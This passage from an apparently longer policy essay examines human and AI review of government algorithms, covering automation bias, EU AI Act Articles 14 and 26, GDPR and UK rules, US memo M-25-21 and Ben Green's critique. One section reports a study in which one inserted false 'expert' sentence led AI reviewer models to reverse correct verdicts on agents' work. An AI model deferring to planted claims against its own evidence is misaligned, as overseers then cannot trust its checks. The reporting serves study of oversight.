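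The experiment is a better measure of participants' willingness to resist discrimination than of their ability to notice it, because they knew what the generic system did. That system was also more accurate than the other one in the researchers' checks, so resisting it could cost money. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Writing this guidance takes little staff time, but it may not change much if managers reward agreement with the system.

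### An AI system as the second reviewer

An agency short of staff might ask another AI system to check the first. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found a weakness that resembles automation bias. They asked four language models, which could inspect the files and run tests, to judge whether software agents had completed tasks such as moving a database. The researchers then added one false sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the model's verdict.

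On the worst combination of model and task, this sentence led the model to reverse 40 percent of the correct verdicts. In one case, a model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still marked the work as failed. For the two Claude models, made by Anthropic, between 67 and 75 percent of the harmful reversals followed this pattern, in which the model found the evidence, drew the right conclusion and then deferred. These two models reversed themselves more often in longer checks.

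A note claiming that a fault existed had far more influence than a note instructing the reader to check for one, and a claim attributed to an expert had more influence than one attributed to another AI system. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but did not eliminate them, and they also blocked some helpful corrections.

Although the experiment involved no benefit claims, it suggests that an agency should give a second reviewer, whether human or AI, the question and the evidence without the first reviewer's answer. An AI check takes almost no staff time, but people must still test how often it catches a wrong first verdict.

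### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits or identify people remotely from their faces are high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. It mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

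For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule does not cover one-to-one checks that only confirm a claimed identity, such as those at a passport gate. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Most government face searches fall into those fields, so the exception could cover much of what the rule was meant to govern.

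Article 14's word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who knows the first one's decision may defer to it. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong matches and wrongly rejects 15 percent of correct ones. If they judge independently and both must confirm a match, they catch 84 percent of wrong matches but reject 28 percent of correct ones. If the second reviewer knows that the first confirmed the match, and defers in half of the cases she would otherwise have rejected, they catch only 72 percent of wrong matches. They catch even fewer if the same lookalikes fool both. Two people comparing the same two faces can satisfy Article 14, whereas Detroit's rules require independent evidence of a link to the crime.

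The second check need not take long. The Western Australian trial, which EU law does not cover, produced about three alerts per deployment, so a second officer would have had about three pairs of faces to compare. But that officer would have had to be available within seconds, before the person walked away.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

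Until then, people in the EU rely mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency could try to avoid this restriction by having an official approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

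The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Agencies may make more such decisions than before, but they must tell people about significant ones and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A British benefit office could therefore automate decisions in cases where the machine's confidence is high, as in the fact-checking experiment, if it had a lawful basis and enough staff to handle the challenges.

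The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, train the people who operate it and, where appropriate, offer timely human review to people harmed by a decision. Agencies must also test these systems before using them and monitor them afterwards, but senior officials can waive the requirements. The memorandum does not bind states or cities, so it would not have applied to MiDAS or to Detroit's police.

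### Does a duty of review protect people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022), a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such duties can make matters worse. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he examined, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He found that most of the research contradicted these policies' shared assumption that people can reliably correct algorithms. In one study he cites, police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

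His second objection is that the promise of review makes a faulty system acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County defended its tool by saying that workers were free to disagree with it. British police likewise defended their national face database by pointing to their training and procedures. When a decision then goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to override the system.

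The examples show that officials use human review to justify these systems, but not how many systems agencies would have abandoned without that justification. Some agencies might have automated the whole decision instead, as Michigan did for thousands of claimants.

Reviewers do catch some errors, as they did in Allegheny County and in the face-matching experiments. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but points to other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' decisions worse. He does not propose removing reviewers, but he argues that their presence should not be enough to permit a system. He has the better case on this point, because a reviewer who catches half of the errors may be worth having and still leave too many people harmed.

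Green would replace this permission with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it suits the task and improves people's decisions, and that the proposed form of review works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. An experiment like Agarwal and colleagues' would provide the kind of evidence he asks for if the agency ran it with its own staff and cases.

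Publishing information about an algorithm is not enough if readers cannot use it to identify the dangers. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's public algorithm register, which describes 18 systems in use. They examined one of these, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare, with eight people from the city government, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. The group identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful denial of benefits and the inability to contest a decision. The study did not measure how often these problems occurred.

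This kind of scrutiny takes little time compared with daily review. If each of the eight people spent two full working days on it, the total would be 128 hours, about half of what 30 reviewers work in a single day. But approval before launch cannot catch a fault that develops later, or one that nobody finds until the system handles real cases, as happened in Allegheny County. An agency would have to repeat the scrutiny when the system or its data changed, and keep measuring its reviewers' catch rate in between.
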